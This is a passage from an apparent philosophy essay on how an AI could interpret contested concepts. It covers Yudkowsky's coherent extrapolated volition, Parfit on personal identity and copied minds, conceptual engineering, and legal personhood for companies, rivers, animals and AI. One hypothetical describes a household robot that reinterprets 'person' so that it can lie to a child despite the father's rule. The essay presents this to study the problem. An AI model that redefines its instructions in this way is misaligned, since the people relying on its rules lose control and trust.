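New Jersey's exemption resembles such an agreement. People who reject brain death keep their own criterion and everyone else keeps the usual one, although neither group has persuaded the other. Negotiation can be difficult on a larger scale. More than 100 observers took part in the attempt to revise the 1981 act, which lasted about two years and left the old text in force. Negotiators also need a rule for what happens if they fail to agree, and that rule favours whoever is content with the status quo. The people with the most at stake in a definition of death can't take part, because they are unconscious by the time it applies to them. Others have to speak for them, and as the Texas case showed, parents and doctors may disagree about who should.

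## Extrapolating what people would mean, tested on personal identity

Developers could have an AI extrapolate how people would apply a concept if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Courts, by contrast, can apply only existing laws, and negotiators usually argue from opinions they already hold. An AI that extrapolated in this way in 1800 might have predicted that people would come to reject slavery, and therefore refused to treat anyone as property.

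Whether someone survives is a hard test for this approach. People rarely doubt who owes them money or whether a friend survived an operation. They would be much less sure if surgeons could divide a brain between two bodies or engineers could copy a mind onto a computer. People have no settled way to describe such cases, and the law wasn't written for them, so an AI would have little to go on except what people might say after further thought.

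### Keeping a value when the theory changes

Extrapolation would be pointless if learning more destroyed people's values. Yudkowsky answers this worry with his principle of rescuing the utility function. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, explains the principle by imagining that our species valued warmth for its own sake. People would want the world to *be* warm, and wouldn't settle for feeling warm in a cold one. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People imagine particles bumping into each other, feel nothing, and despair because they think heat doesn't exist.

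Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude instead that heat exists and has parts. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default value Y as they valued X. People still value socks, for example, after learning that socks are woven thread. The rule is a judgment about what to value, which physics can't settle. Someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is assuming that heat is worth having only if it has no parts, even though they seem to be reporting a discovery. De Blanc's method of matching two models by their predictions doesn't address that assumption.

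Yudkowsky compares three agents:

- A confused agent still has its feelings about warmth, has learned about the particles, and doesn't know how to fit the two together.
- An indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back.
- A reconciled agent feels about moving particles as the confused one feels about warmth.

The confused agent could resolve its tension by becoming either of the others. Yudkowsky admits that a desire for coherence doesn't determine which it should become, because both are consistent and neither wants to change. He can only appeal to the confused agent's own intuition that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing. This is a problem for AI because a system that only removed contradictions from human values could leave people indifferent to everything they used to care about and still meet its own standard.

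When the theory behind a value turns out to be false, sometimes the thing to rescue is the feelings that came before it. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory on which caloric was what made warmth good. After discovering that heat is the motion of particles, they could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they instead return to the feelings they had before the mistaken theory and attach those to the particles. Likewise, someone who thought "good" meant "commanded by God" and then lost their faith could look for the nearest thing to a god, but would probably do better to return to their earlier moral feelings.

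However, it isn't clear how far back to go. Yudkowsky points out that the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. An AI that threw out every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might throw out equal rights too, while one that kept every such belief might produce incompatible doctrines.

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier proposed a procedure that a superintelligent AI might follow to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*. The full procedure goes roughly as follows.

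1. The AI models the mind of every living human in as much detail as it needs, and adds its own knowledge of the world.
2. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how far it can trust each result.
4. It looks for wishes that the idealised people strongly share.
5. It acts on those wishes, which may tell it to replace itself with a different system or to shut down.

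The wish to be a better person matters when people have desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI finds that Fred really hates Steve and believes nobody should kill out of hatred. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing isn't part of his volition. Growing up together matters because people influence each other, and Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate what someone would become alone in a padded cell.

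For the third step, he defines three quantities. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he looked inside, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, Fred wouldn't understand his extrapolated wish at all.

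The idealised people may still want different things. Yudkowsky expected some conflicts to disappear, because many rest on factual errors or bad reasoning. For the rest, he suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, and that preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess.

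In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky says that extrapolated people would probably agree that no AI should turn them into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop any AI from turning people into paperclips, but not intervene in their choice of toppings. He also says the procedure is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead.

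The method for combining wishes can matter as much as the idealisation. Suppose the idealised people bargain, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious flaw in this arrangement, and Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023. Say that 1 percent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and any other dictator would choose it, the lottery is worth this much to everyone else:

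0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would rather accept a future worth nothing than risk the lottery, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for not doing harm.

### Mature folk morality

The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar proposal about concepts in 1998. He starts from folk morality, the network of ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) divide it into three parts. Some beliefs are about which acts are right or wrong, for example that killing is typically wrong. Others connect moral ideas to each other, for example that doing what is best is always permissible. The rest connect moral beliefs to behaviour, for example that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

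Jackson and Pettit write the whole theory as T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where each M is a moral term. They then replace the moral terms with variables, which gives a definition of "right" that contains no moral words:

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here xᵢ replaces rightness, so an act is right if it has the property that plays the role folk morality gives to rightness.

People's present beliefs include contradictions and attitudes they ought to give up. Jackson therefore uses *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would converge on after working through these problems. He asks what would make this idealised theory true, whereas Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they themselves were idealised. Both allow someone to be wrong about what their own words apply to. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives Yudkowsky's matching account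 of meaning, in which someone who asks what is right is asking for the result of extrapolating their present way of making decisions.

Jackson and Pettit accept that people might never converge. Several mature theories might agree about a lot but give moral words slightly different meanings, and some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. They note that philosophers who write books on ethics presumably expect to persuade somebody. But philosophers on every side write such books, so the books are better evidence that philosophers hope to persuade people than that people will converge.

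### Parfit's division case

Derek Parfit's work on survival shows what long reflection can do to a concept. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) first imagines that surgeons move his brain into another body. The resulting person has his character and seems to remember his life, and most people would agree after some thought that this is Parfit. Real patients have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably also survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his and destroyed the other. He then considers an operation described by the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons transplant *both* halves, each into a different body. Two people wake up with his character and apparent memories.

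One answer is that Parfit doesn't survive. But he would have survived if just one transplant had worked, so he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Another is that he survives as one of the two people, but they start out exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. The remaining answer is that he is both of them.

Parfit takes this last answer seriously. He imagines being able to divide his mind during a maths exam, work on a different calculation with each half, and reunite it to write up the better result. He would still be one person, with two streams of thought. After the operation, however, the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognise each other if they met, and he thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people. Describing them as two people who together make up a third would imply that, if they fought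 a duel, three people would be fighting, one on each side and one on both.

Parfit concludes that questions about personal identity needn't always have answers, just as nobody insists that there must be a true answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He later called such questions empty. He argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and he has that with both resulting people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* defines this continuity as overlapping chains of strong psychological connections, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and similarities of character. Parfit compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles your remaining years as death. The only difference, he says, is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

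In Jackson's terms, the folk theory of survival contains beliefs that can't all be true of the divided man. People believe that he would survive with half his brain, that he wouldn't die just because the other half survived too, that one person can't be two, and that surviving means being the same person as someone in the future. Parfit makes the theory consistent by dropping the last belief. This is also a rescue in Yudkowsky's sense, because it transfers the value of survival to continuity.

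This rescue is complicated, though. Yudkowsky imagines people who valued the heat of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers as a single thing called warmth. After learning that the two are physically different, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. "Survival" likewise covers both keeping one's body and continuing one's mental life, which almost always go together in ordinary life.

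### Copied minds

Suppose Ana scans her brain and runs the scan on a computer, creating a copy that thinks and feels as she does. (Whether a computer could do this is disputed.) Ana and her copy both remember her whole life. Many philosophers who define personal identity by psychological continuity add that the continuity must be unique, because one person can't be identical to two. Taken literally, this means that a clinic could end Ana's existence by secretly copying her while she slept, without changing her brain or body.

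If Ana had borrowed $1,000 from a friend before she was copied, it would be unclear who owes it now. If the copy is Ana too, the friend might seem to be owed $2,000. If neither of them is the old Ana, the debt disappears, and people could escape their debts by being copied. Parfit separates such questions from the question of identity. The friend lent $1,000 and should get $1,000 back, so it seems fair to make Ana and the copy jointly responsible for one payment. But if Ana had promised to keep a secret, both should keep it, because either could do harm by revealing it. Both answers depend on what the promise was for, and we can reach them without deciding which of the two is Ana.

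Deletion is a harder case. If Ana and her copy each have forty years ahead of them, Parfit's comparison with the drug implies that she had eighty years to come. Deleting the copy takes away half of them, which is a serious loss even if it isn't quite death. Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, cares mainly about whether somebody will continue his projects and relationships. If someone vaporised him and made a copy somewhere else, he would think of it as teleporting. By that standard, deleting Ana's copy a second after its creation would be a very small loss, because Ana could carry on with everything it cared about. Ten years later, the copy might have its own projects and relationships, which deletion would end.

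The formal definitions of harm can't settle this. If Ana and the copy count as one person, that person survives the deletion, but if they count as two, one of them has lost everything. An AI would need to know how many people there were before it could apply such a definition.

Voting raises the same problem more sharply. Suppose 510 people in a town support a new road and 490 oppose it. If every running mind gets a vote, one opponent can reverse the result by making 21 copies of herself. If she and her copies have to share one vote, copying gives no advantage. But after thirty years they may be strangers with conflicting interests, and each would still have less than a twentieth of a vote. Continuity comes in degrees, so it doesn't determine when one voter has become two. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal, calls counting copies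 a thorny social problem and leaves it open.

Coherent extrapolated volition also has to count people, so it runs into this problem at the first step. When asked how he would define an individual, Yudkowsky answered that programmers should start with the humans alive today, who could then extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees, if their extrapolated wishes favored it. That would work if the AI ran the procedure before anyone could copy a mind. If Ana had already made a million copies of herself, the programmers would have to decide how much weight to give the copies before learning what people would want on reflection.

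Starting with living humans also gives everyone else no say in whether to include them. Yudkowsky replies that if people would care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals, and that animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange. He acknowledges that a development team could use similar arguments to justify extrapolating only its own members' wishes. His remaining reason is that living people can object if a project leaves them out, which makes including all of them a natural point of agreement, though copies on computers might be able to object too.

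### A deeper fact about who survives

The eighteenth-century philosophers Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid would have rejected Parfit's conclusion. John Locke had argued that someone is the same person as whoever had the experiences they remember. Butler replied that people can remember only their own experiences, so remembering an experience can't be what makes it theirs. Both critics thought that a person lasts because the same underlying substance does, and Reid called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". On their view, the division case has a true answer even if nobody can find it, and one of the two resulting people may owe all of the original's debts while the other owes nothing.

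Parfit and Sydney Shoemaker answered Butler with a broader idea of memory that doesn't presuppose identity. Someone "quasi-remembers" an experience if they seem to remember it, *somebody* had it, and it caused the apparent memory in the right way. This removes the circle from Locke's account, but it doesn't show that there is no deeper fact. Parfit said he couldn't see how to disprove the belief that questions of identity always have answers, and that his case could only make that belief seem implausible.

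If there is a deeper fact and people could discover it, extrapolation should take it into account, because the idealised people would know more. Yudkowsky intended this to hold for any moral truth that would persuade everyone with an open mind. But suppose Ana has a soul that leaves no trace in anyone's brain, memory or behaviour, and it stays with her body when she makes the copy. Further knowledge and thought wouldn't reveal it, so idealised people could all agree on the wrong answer. The best protection against that mistake would be not to destroy anyone's body on the theory that a copy is good enough.

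Other philosophers think the deeper fact is biological, and that each of us is essentially a human animal. On this view, the program on the computer clearly isn't Ana, since it isn't an animal. The view is less convincing about transplants. If surgeons moved only her cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another body, the real Ana would be the unconscious body left behind. The person who remembered her life would be someone else, and couldn't be guilty of a crime Ana had committed. David DeGrazia, who defends the biological view, admits that this case is a problem but replies that the view fits our practical concerns much better in the world as we know it. That reply is of little help to a developer who wants an AI to handle a world with copied minds.

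### Whether a community can settle it

On another view, a community's practices settle who survives, so there is nothing to discover or extrapolate. Suppose that people in one city travel to work in a machine that scans them, destroys their bodies and builds new ones at the other end. Travellers come home to their families as usual in the evening and still owe their mortgages. In a second city, everyone regards the machine as a method of suicide and holds a funeral for anyone who uses it. On this view, survival is observer-relative, as money is, and only the travellers from the first city survive the trip.

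Parfit has a strong objection to treating identity as a matter of decision. Someone about to divide would have to think that he will survive if people choose to say he is one of the resulting people, but die if they choose to say he is neither. Parfit finds this hard even to understand, because the choice of words doesn't change what will happen to the person dividing. A defender of the view could answer that people learn what to dread from those around them, and that no further fact proves either city wrong. But this doesn't explain why a frightened traveller should feel better after crossing the city boundary.

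The practices view is much more convincing about debts and votes. A city can make a copy liable for its original's mortgage by passing a law, just as Jahi McMath's legal status differed between two states while her condition stayed the same. So an AI might use the local rules to find out who owes the money, but not to decide whether someone should be afraid.

### When the order of reflection matters

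People may reach different conclusions from the same facts, depending on which they consider first. Suppose Ana hears about the machine in the first city and decides, after some thought, that the person who steps out is the person who stepped in. She then hears about a faulty machine that builds the new body without destroying the old one. Because she has already accepted that a new body is enough for survival, she concludes that she would survive twice. If she had heard about the faulty machine first, she might have decided that the new person was only a replica, and that the ordinary machine kills its users.

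Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of problem. He says versions of Fred from different possible futures would probably write different AIs if asked to write the code for a good one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says the aim is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", meaning the AI should consider all the settled views people might reach and look for what has the most coherent support among them. If Ana accepts the machine in 60 of 100 simulated courses of reflection and rejects it in the other 40, the AI would treat the matter as unsettled and would neither ban the machine nor push her into it.

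That reply is good when the AI can leave the choice to Ana, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether her heirs may inherit her house after she uses the machine. The AI also needs a rule for which courses of reflection to include. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes guide this, but those wishes may also change as people reflect. He recognises that the procedure has to start somewhere. The AI can ask how Ana would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, but not if she were wiser, because it doesn't yet have a definition of "wiser".

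He would let programmers try a different order if the first produced nothing coherent, but only a few times. Otherwise they could keep trying procedures until they found a result they liked. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes the more basic objection that nobody knows whether the process converges, or whether it has only one end point.

### When idealised people drop the concept

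Karnofsky is a real example of someone who gave up the ordinary concept of a lasting self after thinking about it. He believes that he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him, and that his memories create the illusion of a single continuing self. If an AI asked him whether he would survive until tomorrow, his strict answer would be no. If the AI considered only this answer, it might conclude that he had nothing to lose by dying tonight.

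But Karnofsky still cares about tomorrow's Holden, much as he cares about friends and family, and he thinks ordinary death would be bad for all the future selves it prevented. He suggests that readers who find the view horrifying try it for a week, and he expects they would soon feel and act normally. He gave up the concept but kept most of the value, as Yudkowsky's principle recommends. He is one person, and he presents the view as how things feel to him, so this is weak evidence about what most people would do. Still, it suggests that an AI should extrapolate what people care about as well as how they would use a word.

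The same applies to happiness. Ngo suspected that it might stop making sense to someone who completely understood minds, and Yudkowsky lists the worry that happiness is "just neurons firing" among the cases his principle should cover. On his principle, people should keep valuing happiness after they learn what it consists of. But he also admits that an indifferent agent is consistent, so the extrapolation doesn't guarantee that idealised people will follow his advice. Developers could build the advice into the procedure, but they would then decide part of the answer themselves.

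Dropping the concept of a lasting person may also undermine other parts of ethics. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, points out that Parfit later defended theories that seem to need a definite notion of a person. One of them is contractualism, which, roughly, judges principles by whether everyone could accept them. If it is an empty question whether Ana and her copy are the same person, it may be unclear whether they have one objection to a principle or two.

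### When people reject the result

Yudkowsky writes that if ancient Greeks had run the procedure and looked at the outcome, they might have been horrified to see so few glorious deaths in battle. Many Americans of 1800 would have been just as horrified by the America of 2000. He thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to shock us, so shock alone can't prove that the extrapolation went wrong. But it could have gone wrong, and people can't find out if they never look at the result.

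His compromise is a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who sees the result and can answer only yes or no. That person could stop a catastrophe but couldn't rewrite the future to suit themselves. His later account adds a check by everyone who contributed to the project. If the result goes against their extrapolated wishes, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If the second result also goes against the contributors' extrapolated wishes, the AI shuts down. The check protects against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that other people don't have.

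Yudkowsky mentions that a future society might accept moving everyone's mind onto a computer "whether they like it or not". Suppose the idealised people decide that a computer copy of a person preserves everything that matters, while the real Ana has heard all the arguments and still refuses because she thinks the move would kill her. Yudkowsky says that a human helper should respect her refusal, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. He holds an AI to different rules, since it might extrapolate much better.

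Even so, he originally wanted distant extrapolations to count for more when they warn against something than when they call for it. Under that rule, Ana's idealised self could stop her from making a terrible mistake but couldn't easily force her onto a computer. But he then decided that such rules were guesses, and that fixing them at the start might prevent better ones later. Ana's protection would therefore depend on whether the idealised people chose to keep it.

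### Recent defences and an alternative

Yudkowsky later defended the procedure as something people can agree on while disagreeing about almost everything else. Two scientists might believe in very different values for the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI with the other's figure built in, or a compromise between the two. But both could support an AI that weighs the evidence, since each expects the evidence to prove them right. In the same way, people who think copying preserves a person and people who think it kills the person might both accept extrapolation.

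The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both scientists are trying to measure an electron, whereas if Parfit is right, there may be no fact about whether Ana survives for the two sides to discover. Extrapolation would then partly create the answer. A critic of the account adds that people would disagree about whose wishes to count. Some might want to give equal weight to everyone now alive, to everyone who has ever lived, or to future generations, while others might want to give more weight to people who already have more influence.

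*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to define human values by studying which moral intuitions we evolved and why. One advantage is a scientific account of when those intuitions go wrong, for example in situations unlike the ones in which they evolved. The intuitions rank some outcomes clearly, such as the survival of humanity over its extinction, but leave many others unranked. The proposal gives moral weight to a human mind on a computer, because evolution shaped it, but none to an AI that people built. It offers much less guidance on how many votes Ana's copies should have, since our ancestors never met anyone who could copy herself.

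## Revising the concept deliberately, tested on legal personhood

People can settle the question about Ana's copies by making a rule instead of searching their intuitions for the answer. A legislature could decide that a copy shares its original's vote for ten years and then gets a vote of its own. This would deliberately change the concept of "voter", not describe what anyone now means by it or predict what people would mean after long reflection. The rule's supporters would defend it by its effects.

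This is conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) takes it to include assessing a concept, proposing an improvement and trying to get people to adopt it. The Harvard committee did all three with the concept of death.

Legal personhood, the status of having legal rights or duties of one's own, is a good test because governments have deliberately granted and refused it for centuries. Some people now want to grant it to AI systems, and others want to prevent that.

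### From Carnap to Haslanger

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to be exact, simple, similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, and fruitful, meaning that scientists could use it to state many general laws. His example was "fish", which people once took to include whales because they live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, and they can make far more true generalizations about fish in the new sense.

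Carnap's standards suit science better than law. "Living member of the species *Homo sapiens*" is a fairly exact and simple definition of "person", but a court that adopted it for every purpose could no longer enforce a contract against a company.

Sally Haslanger widened the range of purposes for which a concept might be revised. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, points out that someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may want to know what our concept of knowledge is, what kind of thing we have been applying the word to, or what we need such a concept for and which concept would do that job best. She asks the third question about gender and race, and wants concepts that help people fight injustice. On her definition, roughly, women are people whom society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodies. A just society would therefore contain no women in this sense, which Haslanger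 welcomes. Critics object that the definition excludes a queen whom nobody subordinates.

In Haslanger's terms, the question about personhood is what we want the status to do. We might want it to protect someone who can suffer, to give the victims of an accident somebody to sue, or to let a group own a building. One concept may not serve all three purposes well.

Some philosophers add that anyone revising a concept has to say what follows from applying the word, as well as when to apply it. Suppose someone proposes to count every robot that can hold a conversation as a person. To judge this proposal, we need to know whether such robots could legally refuse to work, apply for a passport or object to being sold. If they could do none of these things, they would be persons without rights, and being called a person would protect everyone else less than it does now.

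### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but not for jobs that need a more specialised tool. His answer works well for scientific tasks that need more precise concepts, but less well when someone asks whether switching off an AI would kill a person and a philosopher replies that no AI is a person under an improved definition.

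Haslanger answers that ordinary concepts are vague, which leaves room to stretch or shrink them. She thinks a theorist may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, such as helping to explain the main things people used it to describe. She adds a political condition, which depends on whether the goals behind the change are acceptable and on its effects.

Herman Cappelen replies in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a topic can survive a change of definition. Someone who argued in 1990 that same-sex couples should be able to marry and an official who registers such a marriage today are both talking about marriage, although the law changed in between. But some revisions do change the topic. Burgess and colleagues note that anyone who "improves" the concept of a cow until it applies to foxes has started talking about foxes.

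Neither reply has settled the matter. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that Cappelen's reply works if the objection rests on ordinary judgments about whether two speakers are discussing the same topic, but not if it rests on philosophical grounds. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) criticizes both Cappelen's appeal to topics and the appeal to a concept's function, but concludes that the objection matters less than people think. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory answer to the objection.

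For AI, the objection matters most when someone has given an instruction. Suppose a father tells a household robot never to lie to a person. The robot decides that the most useful concept of a person includes only those who can keep promises, so it starts lying to his three-year-old. Even if its concept is better for some purposes, the robot is no longer following the rule he gave it. A legislature that changes a definition openly avoids this problem, because people can read the new law before they act on it.

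### Whether anyone controls meaning

Cappelen also raises an objection to his own field. He thinks what a word means depends largely on things outside any speaker's head, including the history of its use, the judgments of experts and what the world is like. Nobody controls all of these or understands exactly how they combine, so a philosopher who publishes a better definition may change nothing, though Cappelen thinks people should try anyway.

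A formal decision can change how experts use a concept without persuading everyone else to follow. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Astronomers and textbooks mostly adopted it, but many people still call Pluto a planet.

Law gives people more control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit norms, such as statutes, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Societies have procedures for changing explicit norms, but implicit norms are usually very hard to change on purpose. A parliament can therefore pass a tax law that treats a company as a person, but it can't make people grieve when the company closes. The two kinds of norm still affect each other. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, and Leibo and colleagues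 report that researchers used these differences to show that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes.

Cappelen's objection is also weaker against AI than against philosophers, because an AI that talks with millions of people could gradually change how they use "person".

### Arguing about how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that many disputes that seem to be about facts are really about how people should use a word. One of their examples, borrowed from Peter Ludlow, concerns the racehorse Secretariat. Some American sports fans wanted to include him among the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, and others replied that a horse can't be an athlete. Both sides knew how fast he ran. They disagreed about whether "athlete" should include horses, which mattered because being called an athlete is an honour.

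This helps with one version of Strawson's worry, that two people who define "person" differently may seem to be talking past each other, with nothing left to disagree about once they notice. Plunkett and Sundell can say that the two people still disagree about which definition to use, and that in law a great deal can depend on the choice.

Campaigners against slavery believed that slaves already were persons, so they would have rejected this account of what they were doing. Plunkett and Sundell allow that people can argue about how to use a word without realising it, but a campaigner could answer that usage should change *because* slaves are persons. An AI that described every such dispute as a choice between definitions would be siding against the campaigners on what their dispute was about.

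### Concepts that technology disrupts

New technology often starts these disputes. Some philosophers of technology distinguish three ways it can disrupt concepts. It can leave a gap, as ventilators did in the concept of death. It can create an overlap, in which two concepts with conflicting consequences fit the same thing. For example, an AI that negotiates contracts looks like both an agent and a piece of property. Or it can produce a misfit, in which people apply an existing concept that no longer serves their purposes. In 2023, for example, critics of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development argued that the letter credited AI systems with agency, and so drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

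On this view, conceptual engineering often aims to keep a concept working rather than to improve it. The concept of brain death would not have helped doctors in 1930. Once ventilators came into use, doctors could no longer use the old concept of death to decide when to stop treatment, and the new one gave them a clear criterion again.

Even this modest-sounding kind of revision requires someone to decide which function to preserve. Surgeons used "dead" to decide when they could remove organs, and families used it to know when to start grieving. Brain death served the first purpose well but the second badly for families like Jahi McMath's. A function may also not be worth preserving. Where slavery was legal, the law of persons helped owners keep human beings as property, and restoring that function after a disruption would have been wrong.

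### Who has made and refused legal persons

Companies are the most familiar legal persons that aren't human. This status lets a changing group of people own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued under one name, and the company can outlive all its founders. Legislatures created the general rules, but courts have decided many of the details. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T argued that an exemption for "personal privacy" protected its records from disclosure, because the same law defined "person" to include companies. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "personal" ordinarily refers to human beings, so being a person for one purpose didn't give AT&T every protection a human being has.

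New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after the local Māori had fought for the river for more than a century. They regard it as an ancestor and a living whole. The law doesn't say the river is conscious. Legal personhood gave the Māori and the government a way to govern the river together, drawing on both their legal traditions. Two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the Māori and one by the government. In the same year, an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, but without a comparable settlement. The state government asked who would have to pay if the rivers flooded, and India's Supreme Court soon suspended the ruling.

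Happy, an Asian elephant, came to the Bronx Zoo in the 1970s. An animal rights group later asked New York's courts to move her to a sanctuary, relying on habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court examines whether someone's detention is lawful. In 2022 the state's highest court refused by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and feared that extending it to animals would call into question how people keep pets, farm animals and research animals. It said that the legislature could give animals more protection. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that judges had once used habeas corpus to free slaves, whom the law treated as property. Happy's lawyers wanted legal personhood for her to win a single right, but the majority considered what else might follow from granting it.

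Alabama's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in February 2024. A patient had wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a minor child. The court had earlier applied this law to unborn children in the womb, and it now ruled that the law made no exception for embryos outside the womb. It also cited a voter-approved 2018 amendment to the state constitution in favour of protecting unborn life. The ruling let the parents seek damages, but it also led several clinics to stop fertility treatment because they feared similar lawsuits. Less than three weeks later, the legislature gave clinics immunity without saying whether an embryo is a child, so the court's definition stood.

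Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids any government body, including a court, to recognise AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water as legal persons. Such laws serve to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. They also keep the decision with the legislature, so that no judge can extend the word "person" as Alabama's judges extended "child". But the bans apply whatever future AI systems turn out to be like.

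### Personhood as a bundle

These decisions combine rights and duties in different ways. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society attaches to something it can identify and hold to account. They conclude that personhood isn't a property to be discovered, and argue that societies can separate the obligations in the bundle.

| | Can own property | Can be sued | Can be bought and sold |
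|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whanganui River | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ship | No | Yes | Yes |

Leibo and colleagues use the ship as a model for some AI systems. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court seize and sell the ship to pay for the damage it did. They imagine an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. A government could require such systems to register and to set aside money or buy insurance. It could also cancel a system's registration, so that others would refuse to do business with it. The AI would have duties and could own the money for paying damages, but it couldn't vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it was conscious.

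The comparison with ships has weaknesses. Unlike a ship, an AI might copy itself and operate under another name, which Leibo and colleagues consider the main problem registration has to solve. The bundle might also protect the wrong people. Suppose an AI has to deposit $50,000 and causes $200,000 of damage. If the law treats the AI as the only responsible party, its victims lose $150,000, and an owner who profited from the risk pays nothing more. A duty on the owner would often work better where the owner is known. Leibo and colleagues reply that owners can already argue that they didn't control or foresee what their AI did, and that some systems will have no owner anyone can find.

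They also consider a case where people would want to protect an AI. A family might spend decades with a system trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages, and come to regard it as an ancestor. Telling the family that it feels no pain probably wouldn't persuade them to let someone delete it. The law could protect it for the family's sake, much as New Zealand protected the river. Here, too, the bundle would exist because of what the AI means to people.

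### What a person is owed

Critics object to this. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) accept that AI systems might acquire personhood by degrees. But they argue that a developing AI may reach a point at which it is *entitled* to full moral status, and that using it for purposes alien to it would then be unacceptable, however well the arrangement worked for everyone else. On their view, a society that gave such an AI only the useful parts of the bundle would wrong it.

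Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. They value the idea of dignity because people have learned from painful experience what happens once they start describing others as mere tools. They also say that people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another. But they reject as untenable any theory that implies most people are irrational or immoral. In a society where most people accepted slavery, that principle would have counted against the abolitionists.

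The objection also has a difficulty, because nobody may be able to tell when an AI has reached this point. One of Mossakowski and Grass's criteria is that the AI has special authority about its own thoughts and feelings, and they admit that outsiders can't verify this.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base their test of personhood on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI could have both without being sentient (able to feel anything). They don't think today's systems have these powers, and expect that developers would have to build them in on purpose.

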